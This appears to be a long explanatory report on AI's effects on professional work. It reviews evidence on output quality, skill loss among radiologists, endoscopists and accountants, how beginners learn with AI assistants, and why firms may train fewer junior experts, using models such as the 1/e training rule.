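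Experiments do measure quality, and often find that AI improves it, as Noy and Zhang's did. But more than 70% of the experiments that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed used simple, well-defined tasks. Productivity gains were also smaller in more realistic settings. They ranged from 20% to 60% in controlled experiments and from 15% to 30% in field experiments, and were generally smaller still in observational studies of ordinary workplaces.

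The evidence on quality described so far for law, accounting and consulting consists of benchmarks, short experiments and public embarrassments. In the benchmarks and experiments, graders assessed finished work that no client relied on, so any fault the graders missed stayed hidden.

A better measure would count failures that surface later, as breast screening does with interval cancers. In auditing, the equivalent is a set of accounts that the auditor approved and the company later had to correct. For contracts, it might be a dispute over a clause that a competent lawyer would have written differently. Firms could compare how often these failures follow AI-drafted work and professional work of similar difficulty, but they would have to record how each piece was produced and then wait several years.

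### Why the results differ

The screening programme kept an expert on every scan, while no one corrected the AI translations in the Seattle test. This explains some of the difference between their results, but not all of it. Unreviewed Spanish translations had no more serious errors than the professionals' translations, and software became more complex even though people approved the agents' changes. Quality also depends on how good the AI is at the particular task and whether reviewers look for the faults it tends to introduce.

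The amount of work was also fixed in breast screening. AI did not change the number of women to screen, so the time it saved reduced the radiologists' workload. In software, AI produced more code, so the same developers had more to review. If a team produces 77% more code and reviews it in the same number of hours, each line gets 44% less review time. A company can avoid this by limiting how much AI code it accepts, or by spending some of the time saved on extra review.

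Professions also differ in how soon people learn of errors. Programmers soon notice code that doesn't work, but not code that is merely hard to maintain. A hospital manager who can't read Somali may never learn that an instruction was wrong, especially if the family doesn't return. Missed cancers usually come to light eventually, and the Swedish researchers counted them. But a radiologist gets no immediate warning of a missed cancer, so this feedback is more useful to a screening programme deciding whether to use AI than to the radiologist checking a particular scan.

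The evidence of cause is also stronger in the Swedish study, because random assignment makes it likely that AI-supported reading caused the higher detection rate. In the software studies, developers chose whether to adopt Cursor or agents, and matching can't remove every difference between those who did and those who didn't. These studies are better evidence that code became harder to maintain than that users got a worse product, because they didn't measure whether the extra code gave users features they wanted or whether those features worked.

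## Whether experienced professionals lose skills

The Swedish radiologists found more cancers with AI, but those results don't show whether many months of using it changed how well they read scans on their own. A person's unaided performance can fall even while the person and the AI together do better than before.

### A model of practice and decay

A simple model treats skill as something that fades each year and that unaided practice restores:

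next year's skill = this year's skill − d × this year's skill + g × p

Here d is the share of skill that fades in a year, g is the skill that a full year of unaided practice adds, and p is the share of the work that the person still does unaided. As an illustration, suppose d is 10%, g is 0.1, and the person starts with a skill of 1. If they do all the work unaided, they lose 0.1 and regain 0.1 every year, so their skill stays at 1. If AI takes over 70% of the work, p is 0.3 and practice adds only 0.03 a year. Skill then falls to 0.93 after one year and about 0.71 after five, and it tends towards 0.3, where the yearly loss is also 0.03.

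The numbers in this illustration don't come from data, and real skills may fade much faster. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that people lose half of an unpractised cognitive skill within weeks or months, compared with more than six years in the illustration. With a half-life of three months, and practice that restores skill equally fast, the same person's skill would fall to 0.34 after one year.

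The end point of 0.3 depends on two further assumptions. The first is that every hour of practice counts equally, though the first few cases a month probably do more to maintain a skill than the last few. If practice added 0.1 times the square root of p, skill would be 0.81 after five years and would settle at 0.55. The second is that working with AI gives no practice. If an hour with AI were worth half an hour of unaided work, skill would settle at 0.65. That much practice is more plausible for assistance, where the person still does the work, than for substitution.

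### How a group becomes locked in

Frigerio and colleagues model the same kind of practice and decay in a whole population. Each person works either unaided or with AI, and occasionally copies someone who is doing better. Working unaided benefits people more the more skilled they are, while working with AI benefits them less as more people use it, because AI users' output becomes alike.

Suppose that unaided work is worth 1 to a fully skilled person and 0 to someone who has lost the skill entirely. Suppose also that AI-assisted work is worth 0.85 when hardly anyone uses AI and 0.60 when everyone does. In a group of skilled people who work unaided, nobody gains by switching to AI, because 0.85 is less than 1. If everyone in a group has relied on AI for years and lost the skill, nobody gains by going back, because their unaided work is worth 0 and their AI-assisted work is worth 0.60. Both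 groups stay as they are, although the members of the second are 40% worse off.

A group that has switched to AI may not switch back when the original reason disappears. In the simplest version of the model, a skilled group moves to AI only when the benefit of AI, before any loss from similar output, rises above about 0.93. It then stays with AI until the benefit drops below about 0.33. The gap is much narrower, from 0.96 down to 0.79, when the model tracks each person's skill separately and skills change about as fast as people change how they work. People who still work unaided then remain skilled, and others see their good results and copy them. But someone out of practice will do badly at first if they copy an expert. People who realise this may stay with AI, so the narrower range could understate how hard it is for a group to switch back.

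The model can also produce very different groups with the same average skill. When 40% of people use AI and average skill is 0.6, nearly everyone may be close to 0.6, or the group may be split between experts and people who can hardly do the task. The split appears when people stay with one way of working for a long time. A firm that needs a few experts to call on would do better with the split group, but it could not tell from an average test score which group it had.

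Frigerio and colleagues find that lock-in disappears if people keep enough of their skill while using AI. More varied AI output makes AI-assisted work more valuable, but it also makes returning to unaided work harder, because the sameness of AI output was one of the things limiting how much people used AI.

In the model, AI quality is fixed, but real systems have been improving quickly. Once AI-assisted work is worth more than 1 even when everyone uses it, the group loses nothing by being locked in, as long as the AI remains available.

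### Two colonoscopy studies

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The doctor looks for and removes adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

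Four Polish centres introduced an AI system in late 2021 that marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen. As part of a trial, the system switched on or off automatically depending on the date. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI during about three months before the system arrived and three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

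*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study found no significant loss of unaided performance.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Researchers went back through records | Researchers planned the comparison in advance |
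| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| When the later unaided examinations took place | On AI-free days, while the doctors used AI on other days | After the AI was gone |
| What counted as a find | An adenoma or cancer of any size | A polyp that the doctor judged to be at least 5 mm |
| Unaided examinations, before and after | 795 and 648 | Experienced: 1,075 and 1,045. Less experienced: 678 and 476 |
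| Detection rate, before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3% and 27.2%. Less experienced: 31.9% and 36.3% |
| Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | Experienced: 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). Less experienced: 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

The odds of a find are the share of examinations with a find divided by the share without one. An odds ratio below 1 means the odds fell. The Polish ratio adjusts for patients' age and sex, while the Norwegian ratios adjust only for differences between doctors.

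The Polish drop of 6 percentage points has a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the interval runs from about 23%, a fall, to about 31%, a rise. This rules out a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate, but not one of four or five points. The two studies' odds ratios are only about 1.8 standard errors apart, so their results may differ less than their conclusions suggest.

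Something other than AI may have lowered the Polish detection rate. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the free capacity for people on their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients in the unaided group included more men, which should have raised the rate, but they were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it. Budzyń and colleagues did not know why more than a third of the patients in the comparison were having the examination. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, adds that the study does not report how long doctors took to withdraw the tube. Doctors inspect the bowel mostly during withdrawal, so hurrying it could lower detection considerably.

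The results from the days with AI also raise doubts. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, below the 28.4% they found before they had AI. In 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised the rate by about 8 percentage points. If AI had helped that much here and reduced detection only on days without it, the rate with AI should have been well above 28.4%. Rates could have been lower on both kinds of day because the patients had changed, or because doctors had become less attentive all the time. The drop on AI days could also be chance.

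Budzyń and colleagues suggest another explanation. Earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in their comparison groups had already become worse from using it. Zhou thinks this is hard to support without checking whether those doctors had used AI before.

If AI did cause the drop, disuse is probably not the whole reason. If AI halved the doctors' unaided practice, an unpractised skill would have to halve in about two months for the practice-and-decay model to produce an average fall of a fifth over three months. That rate is within the range Frigerio and colleagues cite for cognitive skills, but it would mean that a doctor with 28 years' experience would find adenomas in half as many patients after two months' leave.

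Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors' attitudes change, making them "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without AI. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was helping them. A doctor used to waiting for the AI's marker may still be able to spot adenomas without it, and may soon do so again once the marker is gone for good. That would fit the Norwegian result, and Pedersen and colleagues also suggest that the loss may be temporary.

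The Norwegian study was less likely to find a loss of skill. Its experienced doctors detected no more polyps with AI (26.7%) than before, so they may have paid little attention to it, and people who don't rely on a tool are unlikely to lose skill because of it. The study also left out polyps smaller than 5 mm. According to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, many of the additional polyps doctors find with AI are very small adenomas, so the Norwegian data would not show a loss of skill in doctors who had come to depend on AI to find those.

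The Polish doctors may have missed mainly the less dangerous growths. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), but this comparison is too imprecise to rule out a fall of nearly half.

A third study is more reassuring about mixing AI-assisted and unaided work. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Japanese hospital that had AI in half its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023. Among 4,712 matched patients, half of them examined without AI, unaided detection did not decline. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve naturally over three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

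*Augmentation or erosion?* treats the Polish finding as a signal that needs further testing. A study would need about 3,400 unaided examinations in each period, several times as many as any of these comparisons had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in adenoma detection from 28% to 25%. Across 10,000 patients, a fall of that size would mean 300 more people leaving with an undetected adenoma.

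### Accountants who lost their software

The accountants in Crowston and Bolici's example, who could no longer carry out one process without their software, worked for a Finnish IT services company with almost 1,000 employees. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues interviewed them for *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), after the company had replaced the software.

The software handled depreciation, the gradual writing down of assets such as buildings and machines. Finnish companies can write an asset down at one rate in their accounts and at another for tax. If nobody tracks the difference, it grows every year and becomes hard to trace. The software calculated both figures, allocated the difference and filled in the tax forms. In 2015 the company's managers replaced it with a general accounting system because they wanted one system for everything. The new system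 left most of the depreciation work to the accountants.

Before the change, the accountants had a chance to say what the new system should do. They didn't ask for the allocation function because they didn't know the old software performed it. One recalled hearing that the company had decided to leave out a "luxury feature", which turned out to be the allocation function. When the balance sheets stopped matching, nobody had allocated the differences for two years, according to the 2018 paper.

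*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) reports that clients then asked how they could trust the company's figures, and that the company had to bring in consultants from the old software's maker. The accountants worked out the method by copying old reports into Excel. They also took compulsory training and wrote manuals, and by mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving.

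The accountants stopped following what the software did because it had hardly ever been wrong. They rarely opened the help function that explained its calculations. One accountant stopped listening during training sessions on tax law because the software would take care of any changes. The one employee responsible for keeping everyone's knowledge up to date left soon after managers decided to drop the software.

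Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe this as a vicious circle. Relying on the software made the accountants complacent, so they paid less attention and their skills faded. Doing the task by hand then became harder, which gave them more reason to rely on the software. Like the locked-in group in the model, they did not want to go back to working by hand, and when the company made them, they asked for automation again.

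The case is good evidence that a company can lose track of what its own work involves, but weaker evidence of how much skill each accountant lost, because nobody tested them before or after. Only three of the people interviewed for the 2018 paper had used both systems, and one of those three had never learned the manual method. The software followed fixed rules and was not AI in the current sense. Generative AI makes more mistakes than this software did, which might keep people more alert, but it can take over many more kinds of task.

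### Evidence from other work

In a survey of US health-care workers cited in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (June 2026), 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. They may be right, but a survey of opinions can't show that their performance has fallen. The article also describes a randomised trial with software engineers, but the trial tested what they learned from a task, not whether they had forgotten anything.

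Frigerio and colleagues cite randomised experiments from 2026 in which Liu and colleagues gave people AI help with mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. Participants did better with the help but could do worse afterwards without it. The title of Liu's paper mentions reduced persistence as well as weaker performance, so part of the drop may come from giving up sooner. Frigerio and colleagues note that such experiments mostly measure short-term effects and don't establish a lasting loss of skill. A firm could address lower persistence by changing how people work, but a lost skill takes time to relearn.

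### When losing a skill matters

If the AI is always available, it may not matter that people do worse without it, just as few people mind that accountants have become slower at long division. This argument depends on what people would still need the skill for.

| Remaining use of the skill | Example | Does constant access to the tool make the loss harmless? |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback | Calculating depreciation by hand after the software is gone | Yes, if access really is constant |
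| Supervision | Noticing that a depreciation report leaves out an allocation | No, as long as the tool can be wrong |
| None | Changing gear by hand in a world of automatic cars | Yes |

Organizations sometimes stop using a tool, even one that works well. The Finnish company gave up reliable software to tidy up its IT system. Zhou's endoscopy unit at Stanford tried an AI system for three months, found no improvement in detection and did not keep it. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues add that a firm without the skill is in a weak position to negotiate with the tool's supplier. If going back to manual work would cost the firm $150,000, the supplier can raise its total charges by nearly that much before the firm would save money by leaving.

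How much fallback skill a firm needs also depends on how quickly the skill would be needed. The accountants had months to relearn the process and could hire consultants in the meantime. Pilots may have only seconds to take over from a failing autopilot, and Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite research that links fatal crashes to pilots whose skills had faded. Pilots therefore have to keep up their own skills, while an accountant may only need a colleague who has stayed in practice.

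Suppose that a firm has ten accountants and a 5% chance each year of losing its software. If nobody could then do the work by hand, the firm would lose $150,000, so its expected loss with nobody in practice is $7,500 a year. Keeping an accountant in practice costs $1,500 a year, and each has a one in three chance of having left by the time the firm needs them. The first practised accountant saves an expected $5,000 a year and the second another $1,667, but a third would save only $556, which is less than the cost of keeping them in practice. The firm should therefore keep two accountants in practice, while the Finnish company had relied on one. Even two may not be enough if practised accountants tend to leave together when the software is lost.

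Even people who always have the tool need the skill to supervise it. A manager at the Finnish company asked an accountant where some numbers in a tax report came from, and the accountant could say only that they came from the software's report. The accountants were still legally responsible for those numbers. An error in the software would have reached the tax office with their approval, just as errors in AI drafts get through when reviewers don't look closely.

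Supervising a task usually takes less skill than doing it. A reviewer of depreciation reports has to know that allocations exist and roughly how large they should be, but doesn't have to calculate them quickly. Careful checking also gives reviewers some practice. After the change of system, one accountant found checking tax figures in Excel painstaking but said it made the whole process clearer. A firm can therefore let its staff become slower at the work and still have competent reviewers, as long as they actually check.

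During a colonoscopy, the AI can mark only what the camera shows, so the doctor still has to steer the camera, rinse the bowel and look behind its folds. A doctor who does this less carefully will find fewer adenomas, even with the AI on. If AI did make the Polish doctors less attentive, this could partly explain why they found fewer adenomas with AI than they had found earlier without it.

Maintaining a skill nobody needs takes time that people could spend learning something useful. But managers can be wrong about which skills are still needed. The Finnish company's managers wanted accountants to understand depreciation themselves, but didn't know how much of the work the software had taken over. A skill can also stop mattering as AI improves, since a reviewer adds little once the AI makes fewer mistakes than the reviewer does.

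To find out whether its staff are losing a skill, a firm can copy the Polish centres, where the AI switched off automatically on certain days. It could pick a few jobs at random each month for staff to do without AI, then have someone grade them alongside similar jobs from before it adopted AI. These jobs would also give the staff some practice. Doing even 5% of the work without AI would take extra time and might lower quality, so the test makes sense only for skills that the firm would need as a fallback or for supervision.

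## Whether beginners still learn

Beginners have no existing skill to lose, so the question is how much they learn compared with people who do the same work without AI. Their output is a poor measure of how much they have learned. Kevin Crowston told Scientific American that people can do well with AI because "they're basically borrowing skills from the AI".

### Performance and learning

Performance is how well a person does a task with AI, while learning is the change in how well they do it without AI. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, writes learning as K₁ − K₀, where K₀ is unaided performance before a period of using AI and K₁ is unaided performance afterwards, including after a delay and on new problems.

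Beginners' performance with AI and their learning can move in opposite directions. Fan describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which about a thousand high-school students practised mathematics with ordinary GPT-4, with a version that gave hints instead of solutions, or without AI.

| Compared with students who had no AI | Practice problems, with AI | Later exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
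| Ordinary GPT-4 | 48% better | 17% worse |
| GPT-4 that gave hints | 127% better | No detectable difference |

A teacher who saw only the practice problems would think that both AI groups had learned more than the rest of the class.

Psychologists partly explain this by what they call desirable difficulties. Recalling a method, noticing a mistake and correcting it make practice slower and less pleasant, but people often remember more afterwards. When an AI supplies the answer, the learner skips that effort and may learn less as a result.

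### Engineers learning a new tool

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial at Anthropic with 52 software engineers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for writing programs that do several things at once. The engineers had up to 35 minutes to write both a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran and a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Everyone had instructions and could search the web. Half also had an AI assistant, running on GPT-4o, that could see their code and write the whole solution if asked.

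Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas they had just used. It covered finding errors, reading code and understanding how Trio works. According to Anthropic, the engineers who had AI during the task averaged 50% and the others 67%. The paper gives a slightly smaller gap, 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large only about 1% of the time.

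The engineers with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group without AI scored higher, even though four of its 26 members ran out of time before completing the second task.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. During the tasks, the median engineer ran into one error with AI and three without it. Some errors were typing slips, but others came from misunderstanding Trio, such as passing it a function's result instead of the function itself. Shen and Tamkin think that fixing these errors taught the engineers what the quiz tested. That is plausible, though they had not planned this part of the analysis in advance. If they are right, engineers who learn with AI get less practice at finding errors, a skill they need to review AI code.

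Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
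| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The 12 people who mostly relied on the AI to write or fix code scored 33% on average, while the 12 who used it to understand the code scored 69%, about the same as the engineers without AI. Engineers who typed out the AI's code by hand scored no better than those who pasted it, so slowing down alone is probably not enough.

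Nobody assigned the engineers to these groups, so those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers or more interested in Trio. An average of two people's scores also means very little.

The trial was also a single session of about an hour, with the quiz straight after the tasks, so it can't show whether the gap would last. The engineers received a flat $150, were told to work as fast as they could, and didn't need Trio for their jobs. They were beginners with Trio, and Anthropic calls them "mostly junior", but more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

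Newer coding agents leave people even less to do than chat assistants do. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computing students build a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some had an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students with the agent produced more accurate pages but understood their code much less well.

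All the students then had to add features with help only from the chatbot. Those who had used the agent did only slightly better, although most had a better page to start from. Among students whose first pages were equally good, the agent users did worse. With the agent, weaker programmers submitted first pages as accurate as stronger programmers' but understood them less, so an employer who looked only at the pages could not have told the two groups apart.

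### Customer service agents who seemed to learn

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024), in *Generative AI at Work*, found more hopeful evidence in a real workplace. They studied 5,172 customer service agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large business software company. An AI assistant suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore. The assistant was a version of GPT-3 that its makers had trained on past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents.

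The company introduced the assistant gradually because it had a limited budget and only two people to run the training sessions. Most agents who got the assistant received it between autumn 2020 and early 2021. The gradual rollout let the researchers compare changes in agents' work when they got the assistant with changes in other agents' work over the same months.

With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth got no significant benefit and the quality of their chats fell slightly. New agents who had the assistant from the start were resolving 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a rate that took eight to ten months for those who never had it.

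These results all measure performance with AI. To look for learning, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used outages, when technical faults stopped the suggestions for anything from a few minutes to a few hours. Agents' chats during outages were about 15% to 25% shorter than before they had the assistant. If they had only been relying on it, they should have been no faster than before. Agents who had used the assistant for three months were faster during outages, but those who had used it for only a month hardly were. The improvement appeared only among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the beginning.

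Outages were rare, so these estimates are imprecise. They also cover only how long each chat lasted, not whether the agent solved the customer's problem. Chats were 10% to 15% shorter when the assistant was working, a smaller drop than the one estimated during outages. Agents probably weren't faster without the assistant than with it, so customers may have had easier problems during the outages. Agents seem to have learned something, but these estimates don't reliably show how much.

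The agents also kept practising. Even on normal days, the assistant offered no suggestions in 30% to 40% of chats, and agents followed only 38% of the suggestions they did get. The assistant only helped agents, and its help was limited by current standards. If a newer system answered customers by itself, beginners would get neither the practice nor the examples.

### Later studies at work

A more recent experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba found a similar pattern in performance. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that the company gave randomly selected customer service agents an assistant that diagnosed problems and proposed solutions. Customer ratings rose most for the agents who had been rated lowest. Ratings fell for the best agents, whose customers were also more likely to come back with the same problem. The researchers left the question of learning to future work.

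Patent law provides a better test. *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025) describes a plan to train some junior and senior lawyers to use an AI drafting tool in their daily work, while others worked as usual. The lawyers would do test tasks at the start and three months later, and outside experts would grade the drafts without knowing who had used AI. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports that in this trial the tool improved senior lawyers' later work without AI, but not junior lawyers'.

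This is the reverse of the customer service result, where beginners gained most. Senior lawyers may be able to see why a suggested clause is better than their own, while juniors can only copy it. The juniors' lack of improvement doesn't mean they lost skill, though. The less experienced endoscopists in the Norwegian study didn't get worse either, but nobody measured whether they would have improved faster without AI.

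### Answers, explanations and feedback

How people use AI could explain much of the disagreement between these studies. Contractor and Reyes ran an experiment with 211 undergraduates, who had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half were allowed to use AI. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, those students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the rest, who averaged 56.3%. A week later the difference was 3.9 points, or about 0.4 of a question on a ten-question test, and the evidence for it was weaker.

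Of the students who used AI, 61% mainly worked with it, typically by asking for explanations. Another 27% mixed this with having it do the work, and 9% mainly had it do the work. Half of Shen and Tamkin's engineers relied on it heavily. If only 9% of the engineers had done so, and the average score for each way of using AI had stayed the same, the AI group would have scored about 66%, almost level with the engineers who had no AI. This assumes that how the engineers used AI caused their scores.

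A larger experiment gives a reason to doubt that assumption. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some people GPT-5 for 11 fraction problems, then took it away for three more. In their second experiment, with a final sample of 585 people, those who had been given AI solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for the others.

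| Use of AI on the earlier problems | Share of the AI group | Later problems solved without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly got answers | 61% | 65% |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 27% | 76% |
| Said they had not used it | 12% | 89% |

People who ignored the AI got much the same practice as people who never had it, yet their solve rate on the later problems was 12 percentage points higher. They were probably more capable or more motivated to begin with. The same may be true, to a lesser degree, of people who asked for hints, although the groups did not differ significantly on an easy test beforehand.

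Bastani's experiment doesn't have this weakness, because the researchers chose which students got hints and which got solutions. It is the best evidence here that the design of the tool matters. Fan notes that even this experiment controlled only which tool students got, since a student can read a hint without thinking about it.

People also seem to learn well when they try a task first and get feedback afterwards. Fan describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. This is a large effect, but responding with empathy is quite a different skill from drafting a contract.

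But a first attempt without AI isn't always necessary. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the group with the highest average score had the AI write their code before they tried to understand it, although that group had only two people. In a trial with about 100 law students at the University of Minnesota, students who used AI early in an assignment did better later on, even without it, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* Midwest Frontier AI notes that the comparison group also used AI, but only to edit the final version. The trial is therefore better evidence about when to use AI than about whether to use it. Minnesota Law Magazine's *Research Insights* (2026) adds that the tasks were more structured than much of lawyers' work and that the long-term effects are unknown.

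Feedback also has to be specific enough for a beginner to use. In a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues, which Fan also describes, 329 students got different kinds of AI feedback. Their odds of revising their work were about three times as high with direct suggestions as with questions that only encouraged reflection. Revising doesn't prove that students learned, but a beginner who doesn't know what is wrong with a draft may get little from being asked to think harder about it.

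The customer service agents got useful feedback without anyone planning it. They saw a reply modelled on the best agents' replies, sent it, and found out almost immediately how the customer reacted. A junior lawyer who accepts an AI's clause may wait years to learn whether it was good. A senior colleague could explain the clause the same day, but only if the firm gives them time.

The time learners spend also matters. Contractor and Reyes gave both groups the same time to study, whereas people at work often use AI to finish sooner. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) suggests that they may learn less as a result. The study covers a commercial mathematics platform for nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. According to Fan's summary, students spent less time on the kinds of problems that AI could solve, and their results fell on supervised tests but rose on unsupervised ones.

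### People who learn only through paid jobs

Freelancers have the least time to spare for learning. Nakul Rajpal's *From Producing to Validating* argues that correcting AI output pays them less than original work did and gives them less practice. It adds that staff programmers can still learn from code reviews and training that their employer pays for, but freelancers have to find the time and money themselves.

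Rajpal expects this to get worse as AI improves. Better drafts need less correction, so even the work of correcting them may disappear, leaving freelancers who have neither kept up their old trade nor learned a new one.

Rajpal mainly offers an argument, drawing on earlier research and on interviews for a study still in preparation. Correcting AI output may teach more than Rajpal allows, as it seems to have done for the engineers who asked questions about finished code. Some freelancers also use AI to teach themselves new skills, although they don't fully trust it as a teacher.

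The financial argument is stronger. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, engineers who had the AI write the code and then asked questions about it took 24 minutes, while those who left the whole task to the AI took 19.5. A freelancer on a fixed fee who took the extra time would earn 19% less per hour. An employer might pay for that time if it expected to keep the worker, but a client who needs only one job done has little reason to.

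## Why firms may train too few new experts

An employer that pays to train a junior risks losing them to a rival. Most of what a young lawyer or analyst learns is just as useful to other firms, and a firm that didn't pay for the training can offer a higher salary. The economist Gary Becker concluded that firms won't pay for general skills like these. Workers can pay for the training themselves by accepting a lower wage while they learn.

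### How juniors pay with routine work

In law, banking and consulting, juniors have usually paid for their training by doing routine work that is worth more to the firm than their salary. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, by the economist Luis Garicano, gives the example of law firms that bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts. An associate who bills 2,000 hours a year brings in $800,000 to $1.2 million, which helps pay for both the associate's salary and the partners' teaching. AI can now do much of this routine work.

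Suppose that a junior's salary and the time seniors spend on teaching cost a firm $200,000, and that the junior's routine work brings in $230,000. The firm makes $30,000 on each junior it trains. If AI takes over most of the routine work and the junior brings in only $80,000, the firm loses $120,000. The training would still be worthwhile overall if it raised what the junior produces over a career by $300,000, because the total benefit of $380,000 would exceed the cost by $180,000. But the $300,000 goes to the junior and later employers, so the firm leaves this benefit, called the training externality, out of its decision.

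A junior with savings could pay the firm the missing $120,000 and still gain overall. Few juniors have that much money, and a bank that lends it can't repossess knowledge if the borrower defaults. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) suggests that firms could require trainees to commit to some years of work at lower pay after training, or that governments could offer grants and loans. According to Silicon Continent, Singapore already refunds up to 90% of wage costs to firms that provide certified training.

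Becker's conclusion is too strong for many real labour markets. *Relational Knowledge Transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2013) notes that other economists have found that firms can profit from teaching general skills when rivals can't tell how well trained a worker is, or when changing jobs is difficult. The firm can then recover its training costs by paying trained workers less than their skills are worth. These firms would have some reason to keep training even if juniors' routine work lost all its value.

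A firm that trains nobody may also go years without a shortage of experts. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues that today's productivity gains come largely from people who became experts before AI existed, and so know what to ask it and where it is likely to be wrong.

### A threshold at Euler's number

Garicano and the economist Luis Rayo have worked out how much AI this bargain can withstand. In their original model, a novice with no money learns from an expert. The novice can leave at any time with everything they have learned, and stays only because there is more to learn. The expert therefore teaches slowly and keeps everything the novice produces until training ends.

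If people discount the future by 10% a year, producing $100,000 a year starting now is worth about as much as producing $110,000 a year starting next year. To keep the novice from leaving, the expert has to raise the value of the novice's knowledge by about 10% a year. The expert has no reason to teach faster, because that would end the free labour sooner.

The expert also has to decide how much to teach for nothing at the start. Let s be the share of a trained person's output that the novice can produce after that first lesson, and r the discount rate. Then

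length of training = ln(1/s) / r

value to the expert = s × ln(1/s) / r

where the value is in years of a trained person's output, discounted to the start. A generous first lesson makes the novice productive immediately but leaves less to teach. With a 10% discount rate, starting the novice at a tenth of full output earns the expert 2.3 years' worth, and starting at four-fifths earns 1.8. The best starting point is 1/e, or about 37%, which earns 3.7 years' worth and makes the training last ten years. Here e is Euler's number, about 2.72. Garicano and Rayo (2017), in *Relational knowledge transfers*, call this the "1/e rule".

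AI changes the training bargain because a novice who knows less than the AI has nothing to offer in return. *Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) defines the expertise leverage ratio as the output of a fully trained person divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. *AI and the Future of Talent* (Garicano, 2025) instead defines it as the value of an expert with AI divided by the value of AI alone.

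When the ratio is above e, AI alone produces less than 37% of what a trained person does, so the expert can still start the novice at the most profitable point. When the ratio is below e, the novice has to start above that point, and the expert has less left to sell. The table applies the simple formula to a law firm, using a 10% discount rate and invented dollar figures.

| | Before AI | Ratio above e | Ratio below e |
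|---|---|---|---|
| Trained lawyer's yearly output | $400,000 | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| AI's yearly output alone | None | $100,000 | $480,000 |
| Expertise leverage ratio | None | 6 | 1.25 |
| Junior's yearly output at the start | $147,000 | $221,000 | $480,000 |
| Length of training | 10 years | 10 years | 2.2 years |
| Value of the junior's work to the firm | $1.47 million | $2.21 million | $1.07 million |

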